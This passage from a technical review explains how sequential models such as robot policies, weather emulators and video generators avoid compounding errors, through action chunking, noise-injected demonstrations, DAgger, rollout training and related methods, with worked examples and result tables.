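The same idea works without a denoiser if the training loss penalises a policy for moving nearby states apart. Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024), in *Stable-BC*, add such a penalty to behaviour cloning. Let z be a small difference between the current state and a recorded one. Near the recorded state it changes as

dz/dt = A·z

where A combines the dynamics of the robot and its surroundings with the policy's response to a change of state. If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, the difference dies out. The penalty adds up the positive real parts over all the recorded states. On the lane, with dx/dt = u and a policy u = r·x, A is simply r, so the penalty is r when r is positive and zero otherwise. One-step training leaves r undetermined when the recordings hardly vary, and the penalty settles at least its sign.

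This does not contradict the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues, because their learner has no model of the system. Stable-BC assumes accurate dynamics for the robot, though not always for its surroundings. When the dynamics of the surroundings are unknown, Mehta and colleagues penalise both growth in the robot's own state and the strength of its reaction to the surroundings. Too much of the second penalty would make the robot ignore its surroundings.

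The guarantee for this case is weak. The bound on the robot's deviation contains the factor exp(‖A₁‖t) − 1, where A₁ is the part of A that describes the robot. This factor grows with time even if A₁ is stable, and with ‖A₁‖ = 1 it reaches about 22,000 after ten seconds. For a single variable with A₁ = −1, a direct calculation gives a factor that never exceeds 1, so the method may be safer than the theorem guarantees.

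In the main experiment, ten people each taught a robot arm to play a simple form of air hockey, and the team counted how many times in a row the arm hit the puck. Stable-BC beat plain behaviour cloning with 15, 60 and 120 seconds of demonstrations. With all 20 minutes, the two performed about equally, though Stable-BC still moved more smoothly. The penalty therefore seems to replace some of the demonstrations that would otherwise show the robot how to recover.

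Among generators, the penalty would suit only those with few state variables, whose trajectories never have to separate.

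## Predicting longer stretches at once

Another remedy is to feed the model's output back as input less often. If a network predicts 100 points of a path in each pass and takes only the last as its next input, a path of 1,000 points takes ten passes instead of 1,000, and the points are still 0.001 seconds apart. The earlier network that pushed displaced states 1 per cent further out at every pass would enlarge an early error 1.1-fold over ten passes, but 21,000-fold over 1,000. This assumes that the network responds to a displaced state no worse when it predicts 100 points than when it predicts one, and that it can learn the longer prediction. GEM-3's failure with 48-hour steps shows that the second assumption does not always hold.

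### Action chunks

In robotics, this method is action chunking. From one observation, the policy predicts the next k actions, and the robot carries out some or all of them without looking again. Zhao, Kumar, Levine and Finn proposed it in its current form in 2023 with ACT, a policy for delicate two-handed tasks on cheap robot arms, and Diffusion Policy appeared at about the same time. Nearly every large robot-learning project since then has used chunks, according to Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*

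A robot can jerk where one chunk ends and the next begins. ACT smooths the joins with temporal ensembling, in which the policy predicts a new chunk at every step, so that several predictions exist for the current action. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) gives the formula for their weighted average:

a_t = Σ w_i · a_t|t−i / Σ w_i

Here a_t|t−i is the action for time t that the policy predicted i steps earlier, and the engineer sets the weights w_i by hand. The robot now uses a new observation at every step, but each observation has only a small influence on each action. Averaging fails when the path forks and the older and newer chunks follow different branches.

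### Why a chunk can tame a bad policy

In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, chunked policies avoided exponential error growth. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove when this happens (*Action Chunking and Data Augmentation Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, 2026, the conference version of their 2025 paper).

Their first assumption is that the system is exponentially stable in open loop, with the constants C and ρ from the earlier definition. The second is that a policy's action changes by at most L times any change in the state. The third is that the chunk's actions are those some policy would choose while controlling an imagined system, and that the policy and imagined system form a stable loop. The imagined system may be very different from the real one.

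If the chunk is long enough, the total squared error of a rollout is at most a constant times the total squared error on the expert's states. The constant depends on C, ρ and L but not on the number of steps, so the error no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with C and L, but it is longer for systems that damp errors slowly.

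For example, suppose a pen's sideways offset x halves at every step when the action u is zero, so that x_next = 0.5·x + u. The recordings never show an offset, and the trained policy behaves as if the rule were x_next = −0.5·x + u. It responds with u = x, which would halve the offset under that rule but actually multiplies it by 1.5. The table starts from an offset of 1.

| Steps taken | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
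|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new observation at every step | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 26 | 130 |
| Chunks of four actions | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

In the second row, the policy plans for an imagined offset that halves at each step, so its four actions are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The actions shrink, and the real system damps the errors they cause. The policy is as wrong as before, but it no longer reacts to the offset its last action caused.

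A chunk of two actions would be too short here, because the offset would grow by a quarter every two steps. In general, a chunk of k actions multiplies the distance between two rollouts by at most

Cρ^k + C²L·k·ρ^(k−1)

The first term is what remains of the old distance, and the second comes from the difference between the two lists of actions. With C = L = 1, the sum falls below 1 at k = 3 if ρ is 0.5 and at k = 35 if ρ is 0.9.

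The robot has to carry out the whole chunk for this to work. If it predicts four actions but carries out only one before looking again, the first row of the table applies again. In an unstable system, a chunk does harm. Suppose the offset grew by 20 per cent per step without correction. The effect of one wrong action would grow more than fourfold over the next eight steps before the policy could respond.

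### Tests in simulation

Zhang and colleagues first used a six-variable version of Simchowitz and colleagues' hard stable system. They trained networks to predict 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 actions, and all reached a training error of one millionth or less. Rollout errors still grew exponentially when feedback was frequent, and predicting actions in chunks reduced the growth.

They then used "tool_hang", a high-precision task from robomimic, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. To rule out other explanations, they trained an expert policy on human data and recorded it with its randomness switched off. The expert's action depended only on the current state, which the learners could observe in full. Chunks therefore couldn't help by reproducing human habits, filling in missing information or choosing between several ways of doing the task.

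The learners predicted 4 to 32 actions at a time and carried out between one action and the whole chunk. With 100 demonstrations, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate, but predicting further ahead had only a small effect. The success rate fell again for very long chunks. At 20 actions per second, an arm that carries out a full chunk of 32 goes without feedback for about a second and a half. Each result covers 50 trials for each of three trained networks.

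This supports the stability explanation, because a low-level position controller should make the arm stable in open loop. But the networks were ordinary predictors, and their training didn't enforce the third assumption, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network's design may provide the missing stability.

They also tried chunking on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without a low-level controller. Carrying out full chunks there was disastrous.

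### Noise in the demonstrations

When the system is unstable without feedback, Simchowitz and colleagues' second lower bound rules out any remedy that leaves the expert's recordings unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore change the recordings. In half of the demonstrations, a computer adds random noise to each action before the robot carries it out, but the recording keeps the action the expert chose. The demonstrations then show how the expert recovers from small errors, and the learner doesn't copy the noise.

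The other half of the demonstrations must be free of noise. Suppose the expert returns to zero in a single step and stays there. If the action has many components, random pushes of size σ almost always leave the robot at about the same distance from zero, and hardly ever at zero. A policy can therefore match every noisy demonstration and still be wrong at zero, where the undisturbed expert stays, but one noise-free demonstration is enough to expose the mistake.

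The second theorem assumes that the expert's closed loop is stable and that the dynamics and policies are smooth. The total squared error of a rollout is then at most a constant times

(T/σ²) · (error on the mixed demonstrations)

with T counted in steps, so the factor grows linearly instead of exponentially. The noise doesn't have to shrink as the policy improves, and σ can be as large as the smoothness of the system allows.

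Adding random noise to the actions is enough because the policy's mistakes also enter through the actions. If the noise hardly moves the robot in some direction, the policy's mistakes hardly move it that way either, so the learner needs little data about that direction.

On HalfCheetah, the largest noise changed each of the six action values by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Policies improved when the recordings stored the expert's intended actions and failed badly when they stored the noisy ones. The method performed about as well as DAgger, which has to return to the expert several times. On "tool_hang", adding a little noise to half of 50 demonstrations also helped. Zhang and colleagues warn that noise makes long chunks harder to learn, because the learner then has to predict the expert's reactions to pushes that haven't happened yet.

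They acknowledge that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for very dexterous robots. The smoothness assumption also fails for some controllers, and physical contact is difficult too because forces change abruptly when a gripper touches a cup.

### Are manipulation tasks stable?

In a blog post about the paper, Zhang and colleagues say that the robot's state is stable because of its controller, while the objects around it are at worst marginally stable. If the arm pushes a cup 1 mm too far, the cup stays there, so the error neither grows nor shrinks.

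In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested this on twelve simulated tasks. At each chosen state, Goyal added a small error to the arm's movement in one action, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and measured how the deviation changed over up to 24 steps. In most states, the change was too small or too uncertain to classify. In the rest, the deviation grew more often than it shrank.

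On human demonstrations from robomimic, the median deviation grew by 0.9 per cent per step when the arm moved a can and by 1.7 per cent in a task with a square nut. It grew even faster on "tool_hang". At 1.7 per cent per step, an error grows by only about 15 per cent over a chunk of eight actions, so chunks can still be safe. Chunks helped Zhang and colleagues a lot on "tool_hang" despite the faster growth, so the strict contraction in their theorem is probably not the whole explanation. Shorter chunks would not reliably fix this growth, since Goyal found that letting the policy observe again rarely made growing deviations shrink.

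Lazzati and colleagues dispute another common explanation, that chunks help because the policy makes fewer decisions. They took a policy trained to predict 20 actions and ran it with a delay. At every step, it predicted actions from an observation several steps old, and the robot carried out only the action meant for that step. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, yet it matched or beat chunked execution on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations. In some other settings a fixed delay was not enough, but a mixture of random delays matched chunking in all of them, including on real robots.

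This result fits the stability argument. In the pen example, a policy with a delay of three steps uses the fourth planned action, which is one eighth of the old offset. Each new offset is half the last one plus an eighth of an earlier one, so offsets shrink. The policy is protected because it responds late and weakly to its own errors, and predicting actions in chunks is one way to get that response.

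Human habits also help explain why chunking works. Lazzati and colleagues found that an observation from ten steps earlier predicts a demonstrator's action better than the current observation does. They attribute the rest of the gain to an ensemble-like effect, because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from observations made anywhere from zero to many steps earlier. Chunking probably works for several reasons, and their relative importance differs between tasks.

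### Slower reactions

A robot can't respond to a surprise while it is carrying out a chunk of predicted actions. *Improving Generative Behavior Cloning via Self-Guidance and Adaptive Chunking* (Lee et al., 2025) gives the usual setting for Diffusion Policy as 16 predicted actions, of which the robot carries out eight. At 30 actions per second, those eight take about a quarter of a second.

They tested the trade-off with π0, a large pre-trained robot policy, on tasks with moving targets. When the targets moved slowly, the policy succeeded in 82.0 per cent of trials with chunks and 73.4 per cent with a new prediction at every step. When they moved fast, the figures were 12.2 and 14.4 per cent. These results may be wrong, because the paper prints the same figures for a second policy, OpenVLA-OFT, which is almost certainly a copying error.

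Their adaptive chunking switches between the two modes. At every step, the policy predicts a new chunk, and the program compares its first action with the next action in the stored chunk. If the two point in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 or 0.99), the robot continues with the stored chunk. Otherwise, the new chunk replaces it. The predictions tend to agree while the arm carries an object and disagree while it grasps one, so the robot reacts quickly when precision matters. The rule misses changes in speed alone because cosine similarity ignores magnitude.

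So and colleagues combined this rule with self-guidance, which steers each sample away from what the policy would have done one observation earlier. With a 100-step sampler, the combination beat Diffusion Policy by an average of 19.6 per cent on six disturbed tasks, where Diffusion Policy made a new prediction at every step. On static tasks, where Diffusion Policy used chunks, the gain was 1.9 per cent, so fixed chunks are hard to improve on when nothing unexpected happens.

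The switching rule itself improved performance on Push-T, scoring 0.72 in a test of different similarity measures, against 0.50 for the ordinary policy. But the program has to run the network at every step to make the rule's comparison, so adaptive chunking loses the usual saving in computing time.

### Predicting up to the next key position

A chunk of fixed length can end partway through a step of the task, such as a grasp. *SegDiff* (Cao, Cao et al., 2026) trains a diffusion model to predict the whole path from the current state to the next keypose, a point where the gripper opens or closes or the arm nearly stops. Because the distance to the next keypose varies, *SegDiff* resamples every path to the same number of points, 25 in one of its two simulated benchmarks.

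SegDiff predicts this path again at every step but carries out only one action, a blend of one quarter new prediction and three quarters stored path. The information behind that action is on average about three steps old, so SegDiff resembles a delayed policy, even though its network receives a new observation at every step.

Blending would fail at a fork or after a disturbance, so the program checks the stored path first. It runs the sampler backwards to find the noise that produces the stored path, then denoises this noise using the newest observation to reconstruct the path. If the result is far from the stored path, the stored path is out of date and the program discards it. If the result is close but a fresh sample is far away, the fresh sample probably follows another branch, and the program uses the reconstructed path instead.

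On ten simulated tasks, SegDiff succeeded in 86.7 per cent of trials, compared with 75.6 per cent for the best earlier method and 54.4 per cent for Diffusion Policy. The check on the stored path made no difference in these simulations, because little in them changes unexpectedly, but it helped on a real arm. When someone moved a banana during the grasp, SegDiff succeeded in nine of ten trials with the check and five without it. In another task, where the arm could grasp a piece of cardboard from the left or the right, Diffusion Policy succeeded in eight of ten trials without temporal ensembling and four with it, as one would expect if the averaged path falls between the two grasps.

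Cao and colleagues also argue mathematically that errors grow more slowly in SegDiff. For ordinary short chunks, they derive a total deviation proportional to εT², where ε is the policy's error and T is the number of steps. For SegDiff, they derive an upper bound proportional to εS, where S is the length of the longest segment between keyposes. The comparison is misleading because the first figure is a sum over all steps and the second is the largest single deviation.

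The table gives comparable figures for 200 steps, split into four segments of 50. The figures are in units of ε and use their assumption that the system neither amplifies nor damps errors.

| Measure | Errors add up over all 200 steps | Errors reset at each keypose |
|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation | 200 | 50 |
| Sum of deviations | 20,100 | 5,100 |

The advantage is therefore fourfold, matching the number of segments, and comes entirely from the reset. Cao and colleagues assume that reaching a keypose physically removes the error, as when a closing gripper centres an object between its fingers. This is plausible for some grasps but not for a point where the arm merely stops. Where it does happen, it would help any other policy just as much. The argument also leaves out covariate shift, because it assumes that the policy's error never exceeds ε, even in states far from the demonstrations.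 The evidence for SegDiff is its success rate rather than this argument.

### Every moment directly from the start

A generator never has to take its own outputs as inputs if it produces each future state directly from the starting state. In *Continuous Ensemble Weather Forecasting with Diffusion Models*, Andrae, Landelius and colleagues (2024) train a network that takes the lead time as an input, so it can forecast the weather 6 hours or 60 hours ahead in one draw. It can also produce the forecasts for all lead times in parallel.

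Forecasts drawn separately for each lead time do not form a coherent trajectory. The forecast for noon could contain a storm that is missing from the forecast for one o'clock. Andrae and colleagues solve this by starting the draws for every lead time from the same random noise. Their sampler is deterministic once the noise is fixed, so if the network responds smoothly to the lead time, the forecast also changes smoothly. A different starting noise gives a different possible future.

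A drawback of shared noise is that one state then determines the whole trajectory. On the lane, a path that is 1 mm to the left at one moment would stay about 1 mm to the left, without the draughtsman's wobble. In the weather forecasts, the changes from hour to hour became too small as the lead time grew.

Letting the noise change slowly prevents this. For two lead times Δ apart, the second noise z′ follows from the first noise z by

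z′ = c·z + √(1 − c²)·ν, with c = exp(−κΔ)

where ν is fresh noise and κ sets how quickly the old noise fades. The forecast for any single moment has the same distribution as before, and only the connection between moments changes. But training never shows the network two future states together, so it doesn't learn this connection. The engineer chooses κ, and nothing guarantees that one value suits both a fast-moving front and a slow warm spell.

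Direct forecasts also get worse the further ahead they predict, because the starting state contains less information about the target. Andrae and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches. Their model rolls out in 24-hour steps and generates the hours in between directly from the start of each step. The table shows the error score for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level, where lower is better.

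| Method | Steps in the chain for 10 days | Score at 5 days | Score at 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout in 6-hour steps | 40 | 288 | 392 |
| Every lead time directly from the start | 1 | 321 | 407 |
| 24-hour rollout, 6-hourly states filled in | 10 | 257 | 355 |
| 24-hour rollout only | 10 | 243 | 335 |

The purely direct method scored worst, and its forecasts were overconfident, with a spread only about 0.6 times their error. The combination was better than the 6-hour rollout and nearly as good as the 24-hour one. It also kept its accuracy with hourly output, where an ordinary hourly rollout did much worse. These tests used a very coarse 5.6-degree grid and five weather variables, so they don't show that the method works at the resolution of operational forecasts.

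The network can produce forecasts for hours it never trained on. A version trained on lead times two hours apart did about as well at hourly output as one trained on every hour. It was weaker in the first hour of each 24-hour step for quantities that change quickly, such as ground temperature, because it had no shorter lead time to interpolate from. The joins between 24-hour steps are also weak because the noise before a join is unrelated to the noise after it. Andrae and colleagues leave linking the noise across steps to future work.

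## Training on the states a model reaches by itself

Chunks and direct forecasts reduce how often a model receives its own output. A model that must still receive it at every step can train on the states it reaches in its own rollouts. This addresses the covariate shift directly, but each new state needs a correct output, and the recordings contain correct outputs only for recorded states.

### An expert who labels the learner's states

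In imitation learning, the expert can supply the missing outputs. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the algorithm that Ross and colleagues built on this idea:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy control the system, and save every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and train the next policy on the whole collection.
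5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can take over at randomly chosen steps so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.

In the lane example, the draughtsman looks at a pen that has drifted 5 mm off the centre line and marks where he would move it next. His own paths don't determine how the policy should respond when the pen is off the line, but the training data now includes his correction.

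The proof of the guarantee has two parts. The first compares the cost when the expert takes over after the learner has acted for t steps with the cost when the expert takes over one step later. The two cases differ in a single decision. If the learner would have chosen the expert's action, the cost is the same, and if not, the extra cost is at most u. Summing these differences over all T steps gives the learner's total extra cost compared with the expert, which is at most uεT, where ε is the learner's error rate on its own states.

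The second part shows that training can make this ε small, even though each new policy reaches new states. Ross and colleagues treat the rounds as a repeated game, in which the loss in each round is the current policy's error on the states it reaches. Always choosing the policy that fits all the earlier rounds best is a "no-regret" strategy when the loss is strongly convex (curved like a bowl). Over many rounds, its average loss approaches ε_N, the average loss of the best single policy for all the collected states. At least one policy in the sequence must do as well as the average. If the number of rounds is roughly proportional to uT, some policy therefore satisfies

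J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant

With T = 100, an error rate of 0.001 and u = 2, the middle term is 0.2, compared with 10 in the εT² bound.

The guarantee is useful only if the expert can recover quickly. If one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. A single policy must also be able to copy the expert in all the states the learners visited, which is harder than copying the expert along the expert's own path.

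Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A linear controller steered from features of the game image, and a human supplied the correct joystick positions. With behaviour cloning, adding more human laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap each, the kart no longer fell. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the behaviour-cloning policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the training data had no examples of getting free.

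### Disturbing the expert while recording

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) lists three drawbacks of DAgger: people find it tedious to correct a robot's states after the fact, a half-trained robot can get into dangerous situations, and every round requires more training. DART keeps the expert in control but adds random noise to the expert's commands during recording, so that the recordings include recoveries. Zhang and colleagues later added noise in the same way.

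The noise should resemble the errors the robot will make. The team trains a policy on the first recordings and measures the difference d between its actions and the expert's on held-out recordings. They set the covariance of the noise to the average of d·dᵀ, which for a one-dimensional action is the mean squared error. If the robot errs mostly in one joint, the noise is mostly in that joint. Since errors are larger in a rollout than on the expert's states, the team also scales the noise up by a guessed factor.

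If the loss per step is at most 1, the total loss over T steps on the noisy recordings differs from the total loss in the robot's own rollouts by at most T·√(KL/2), where KL is the divergence of the robot's trajectories from the noisy expert's. As with noise-free dynamics, the divergence from a deterministic expert is infinite as soon as the robot errs. If the expert's actions are noisy, the divergence can be finite, provided that the robot's actions are slightly random too.

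On four simulated walking and running tasks, DART matched DAgger. For a humanoid with 17 action variables, it took a third of DAgger's computing time. During data collection, the expert lost only 5 per cent of its reward when DART added noise to its actions, while the policies that DAgger ran scored over 80 per cent below the expert. Noise of equal size in every direction did badly, but it may have been too strong, with a standard deviation of 1 for every action. Zhang and colleagues got good results with weaker noise of this kind.

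Four people taught a real robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Each gave 10 demonstrations without noise and then 30 more with each method. The robot succeeded in 49 per cent of trials with behaviour cloning, 79 per cent with the noise scaled up by 3, and 72 per cent with it scaled up by 6. The team suspects that the stronger noise made it harder for people to demonstrate well. They also point out that noise does not help if the robot can match the expert perfectly and has enough data.

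### The correct target after a generator's mistake

A video or weather generator has no expert to ask, but an expert isn't needed when the correct output doesn't depend on the model's earlier outputs. Ross and colleagues also used DAgger to read handwritten words letter by letter, with the previously predicted letter as an extra input. The image determines the correct letter whatever the program wrote before, so the original labels stayed correct. Accuracy was 82 per cent without the extra input, 83.6 per cent when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5 per cent with DAgger.

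For most generators, however, the correct next state depends on the previous one. Suppose a pen has strayed 5 mm to the left, and the draughtsman would steer it halfway back in one step. Researchers have trained generators on several targets for the pen's next position.

| Training target | Offset after the next step |
|---|---|
| The next point in the recording | 0 mm |
| The true response to the displaced point | 2.5 mm |
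| A path that drifted, run backwards | The offset one step before it reached 5 mm |
| No target for single steps, only a score for the whole path | Any, if the paths as a whole look real |

The recorded next point is the easiest training target to get. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes Data as Demonstrator, a 2015 method that uses this target to adapt DAgger to multi-step prediction, with the recording as the expert.

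*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio et al., 2015) applied a similar idea to text. Before predicting each word, the network receives either the recorded previous word, with probability p, or one drawn from its own predictions. The target is always the recorded next word. An untrained network would produce nonsense, so p starts near 1 and falls during training.

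The team tested this on image captions with CIDEr, a score for overlap with captions written by people. One-step training scored 89.5 and scheduled sampling 92.1. Drawing every word from the model throughout training scored only 49.7. Scheduled sampling with random words in place of the model's own scored 90.9, so by this measure more than half of the gain did not depend on the model's own mistakes. On BLEU-4, another overlap score, random words produced only about a fifth of the gain.

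Scheduled sampling feeds the network some of its own words but still takes every target from the recorded caption. Suppose the caption is "a man rides a horse" and the network draws "horse" as its second word, perhaps on the way to "a horse carries a man". The target for the third word is still "rides", so the network learns to write "a horse rides". *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) shows that this training objective is improper, meaning that the true distribution does not get the best score. The method can therefore settle on the wrong model even with unlimited data.

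An example with two symbols makes the size of the error clear. Half of the recorded sequences are AA and half are BB. When the network receives a recorded A, the next symbol is always A. When it receives an A that it drew itself, the recording is just as likely to be BB, so the target is A only half the time. The network therefore learns to follow A with A with probability

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

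At p = 0.5, the two symbols match with probability 0.75, so a quarter of the generated sequences are AB or BA, which never occur in the recordings. At p = 0, the two symbols are unrelated. Bengio and colleagues attribute the poor result of always sampling to the difficulty of learning that way, but this arithmetic suggests that the training target was also a cause.

### Rollout training for simulators

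Rollout training, which GEM-3 and the ocean models used, also uses the recording as the target for every state the model generates. This is much less of a problem in a deterministic system, because the true rule reproduces the recording exactly and so has zero loss.

*APEBench* (Koehler, Westermann and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for learned simulators, includes an example small enough to check by hand. A pattern made of a few waves moves along a ring of 30 grid points at three quarters of a grid cell per step. The model has two weights, one for a point's own value and one for its neighbour's. Two weights cannot move every wave correctly, so training produces a compromise. The table compares training on one step with training on 50. An error of 1 is as large as the pattern itself. The wave factors follow from the published weights, and in the true system each wave has a factor of 1.

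| | Trained on 1 step | Trained on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Error after 1 step | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| Error after 50 steps | above 1 | 0.731 |
| Growth of the longest wave per step | 1.042 | 1.009 |
| Growth of the shortest wave per step | 0.942 | 0.913 |

One-step training lets the longest wave grow by 4 per cent per step because this offsets the shrinking of the shorter waves and lowers the average error. Over 50 steps, that growth multiplies the longest wave nearly eightfold, while a shrinking wave can at most disappear. Rollout training makes the first step less accurate but removes most of the growth.

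Koehler and colleagues found the same trade-off in neural networks that had to move a pattern 10.5 grid cells per step. All the networks in the next table were trained for about the same computing time, so those with shorter training rollouts received more weight updates. The thesis *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* reprints these results, which are medians over 50 networks.

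| Steps per training rollout | Error at step 1 | Step 20 | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.951 | above 1 | above 1 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.685 | above 1 | above 1 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.088 | 0.285 | 0.799 |
| 15 | 0.015 | 0.082 | 0.169 | 0.297 | 0.418 |

Between steps 20 and 30, the error of the one-step network grows by about 17 per cent per step, although the true pattern only moves. The ten-step network's error grows by a nearly constant 0.017 every ten steps until step 50, so the growth is roughly linear rather than exponential. The 15-step network is worse than the ten-step one for the first 100 steps, because each of its steps is less accurate, but it is better by step 150. The best training length therefore depends on how long the rollout must be.

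Extra updates also helped one-step training a great deal. The one-step network's error passed 1 by step 10 when all the networks made the same number of updates, but stayed below 1 until just after step 50 when the one-step network made extra updates.

A simulator can also serve as the expert. In Koehler and colleagues' diverted-chain training, a classical solver computes the correct next state from each state the network reaches, and that becomes the training target. On the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes shallow-water waves, the error at step 100 was 2.33 after one-step training, 0.89 after five-step rollout training and 0.18 after diverted-chain training. On two other equations, ordinary rollout training had a slightly lower error at step 100 than diverted-chain training. The method needs a solver that runs during training, so it can't be used for video or for weather models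 trained on observations.

Rollout training feeds the network its own earlier outputs, and it also passes gradients from late errors back to the earlier steps that caused them. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (List, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separates these effects by running rollouts without passing gradients back through time. Across several physical systems, this method was nearly as accurate as full rollout training. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training the network on states it reaches itself, as DAgger does.

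### Weather models and blurred forecasts

Cai and Lin apply this idea with a single step. Their method, self-output fine-tuning (SOFT), takes a model that has finished ordinary training, gives it its own one-step forecasts as inputs, and trains it to predict the next step. They argue that one step is enough because their classifier could already tell the first forecast from real weather.

In rollouts of the untuned model, the FID between forecasts and real weather, which measures the shift, rose from 0.007 after 6 hours to 1.105 after 168. Over the same period, the average error in temperature near the ground rose from 0.6 to 2.6 degrees. Both would rise to some extent in any long forecast, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that one causes the other. Better evidence comes from forecasts that jumped straight to the target time, because their error grew much more slowly than that of the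 rollouts.

With SOFT, the temperature error stayed below that of the untuned model throughout the 168 hours. The model never trains on the much larger shifts that come late in a rollout, so the method relies on small early corrections to keep those shifts from developing. The recorded weather is also a nearly correct training target, since it has little time to diverge from a slightly wrong forecast in one step.

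Training on longer rollouts against the recorded target blurs the forecasts. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) reports that rollout training lowers the error of long forecasts but makes them resemble the average of many possible forecasts. Suppose that after 12 steps the position of a ripple is uncertain by about a sixth of its wavelength. The average over the possible positions has only 61 per cent of the ripple's strength, and predicting this average gives the lowest expected squared error. If the network spreads the smoothing evenly, it weakens the ripple by 4 per cent per step. After 40 steps, only 19 per cent of the ripple's strength would remain, unless the network restores some of it.

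Subramanian and colleagues fine-tune with rollouts only during a short final phase of training. They can instead use that phase to train the same model with a loss that preserves fine detail, so a forecaster can choose between low average error and sharp maps. GEM-3 avoids much of this conflict because it trains on sets of random forecasts with a score that does not reward blurring.

### Whole clips, reversed clips and damaged clips

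In video, the recorded target stops being useful sooner. If the recorded dog runs left and the generated dog runs right, the next recorded frame does not show what should follow the generated one.

*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a video model without a frame-by-frame target. During training, the model generates a complete clip, conditioning each frame on the ones it has already generated, and the loss measures how far the distribution of these clips is from that of real ones. Some versions of the loss use a classifier trained to distinguish generated clips from real ones, an approach that *Professor Forcing* (2016) had applied to recurrent networks. Others use a teacher, a pretrained diffusion model that generates all the frames of a clip together.

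Pedersen and colleagues' reversed chain rule shows why this can work. It averages the one-step errors over the states that the model itself reaches, so a score for the whole clip tests the model in the same states where DAgger would query the expert.

To limit computation, the model uses only a few denoising steps per frame, and the gradient passes through only part of the chain. Once trained, it generates 17 frames per second on one H100 graphics processor, with a delay of less than a second. Huang and colleagues report that its quality matches or exceeds that of much slower models that generate all frames together.

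Po and colleagues note that the reversed divergence suppresses diversity. At a fork where half the recorded paths turn left, a model that always turns left has a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69. The divergence is far larger for a model that generates paths between the branches, so the loss penalises implausible clips much more than missing ones.

Po and colleagues' own method, BAgger, needs no teacher. It generates a clip that starts with real frames and gradually degrades, then plays it backwards. The reversed clip goes from bad frames to good ones, so the model can learn from it how to recover. The team started with 55,000 real clips and added 27,000 reversed ones in each round, as DAgger adds labelled states. Each generated clip lasts five seconds and has seven chunks, of which only the first is real. In training on the reversed clip, the four most degraded chunks serve as the history,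 and the model learns to generate the other three.

In the lane example, this means running a stray path backwards to the centre line, so the pen also travels the wrong way along the lane. Similarly, a video of a shattering glass becomes one of a glass assembling itself. Po and colleagues assume that reversed videos are still plausible videos, and they change the text prompt to say that the clip runs in reverse. The model then has to apply what it learned from reversed clips to normal ones. Only about one of the three target chunks is real video. The other two come from early in the model's rollout, where the errors are still small. In side-by-side comparisons of 30-second videos, BAgger kept the subject, layout and contrast more stable than four other methods, including Self Forcing.

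Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling*, return to the recorded target but damage the history only partly. Their method, Resampling Forcing, works as follows:

1. Mix each recorded frame with a share t of random noise.
2. Let the current model remove the noise, with the already damaged earlier frames as its history.
3. Train the model to generate the original frames from this damaged history.

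No gradient flows through the first two steps. Because part of the real frame survives, the damaged clip still shows the same dog running left, so the recorded next frame remains a reasonable target. At t = 0, the method is ordinary one-step training. A large t leaves more room to correct errors but lets the content drift from the history. About two thirds of the initial draws of t fall between 0.27 and 0.73, and a further adjustment shifts them towards lower noise.

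Guo and colleagues aim for errors that settle at a nearly constant level, as errors do under contraction. They argue that Self Forcing loses quality in longer videos because its teacher was trained only on short clips. In their own method, every history frame starts from a recorded one, so errors that build up slowly, such as a gradual change in colour, can appear only partly in training.

### Drift and lost memory

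A long video can also go wrong without any drift. If the camera turns away from a red door and returns after the frames showing the door have left the model's input, the model may generate a blue door. The video is then inconsistent, even though every frame looks real.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analyses of Auto-Regressive Video Diffusion Models*, distinguish this forgetting from the gradual loss of image quality. They measure forgetting by conditional mutual information, which is how much information earlier frames contain about the next output beyond what is already in the model's input. They prove that giving the model more past frames steadily reduces forgetting. Because standard quality scores don't detect forgetting, they tested whether models could recover a specific earlier detail in two game-like environments, DMLab and Minecraft.

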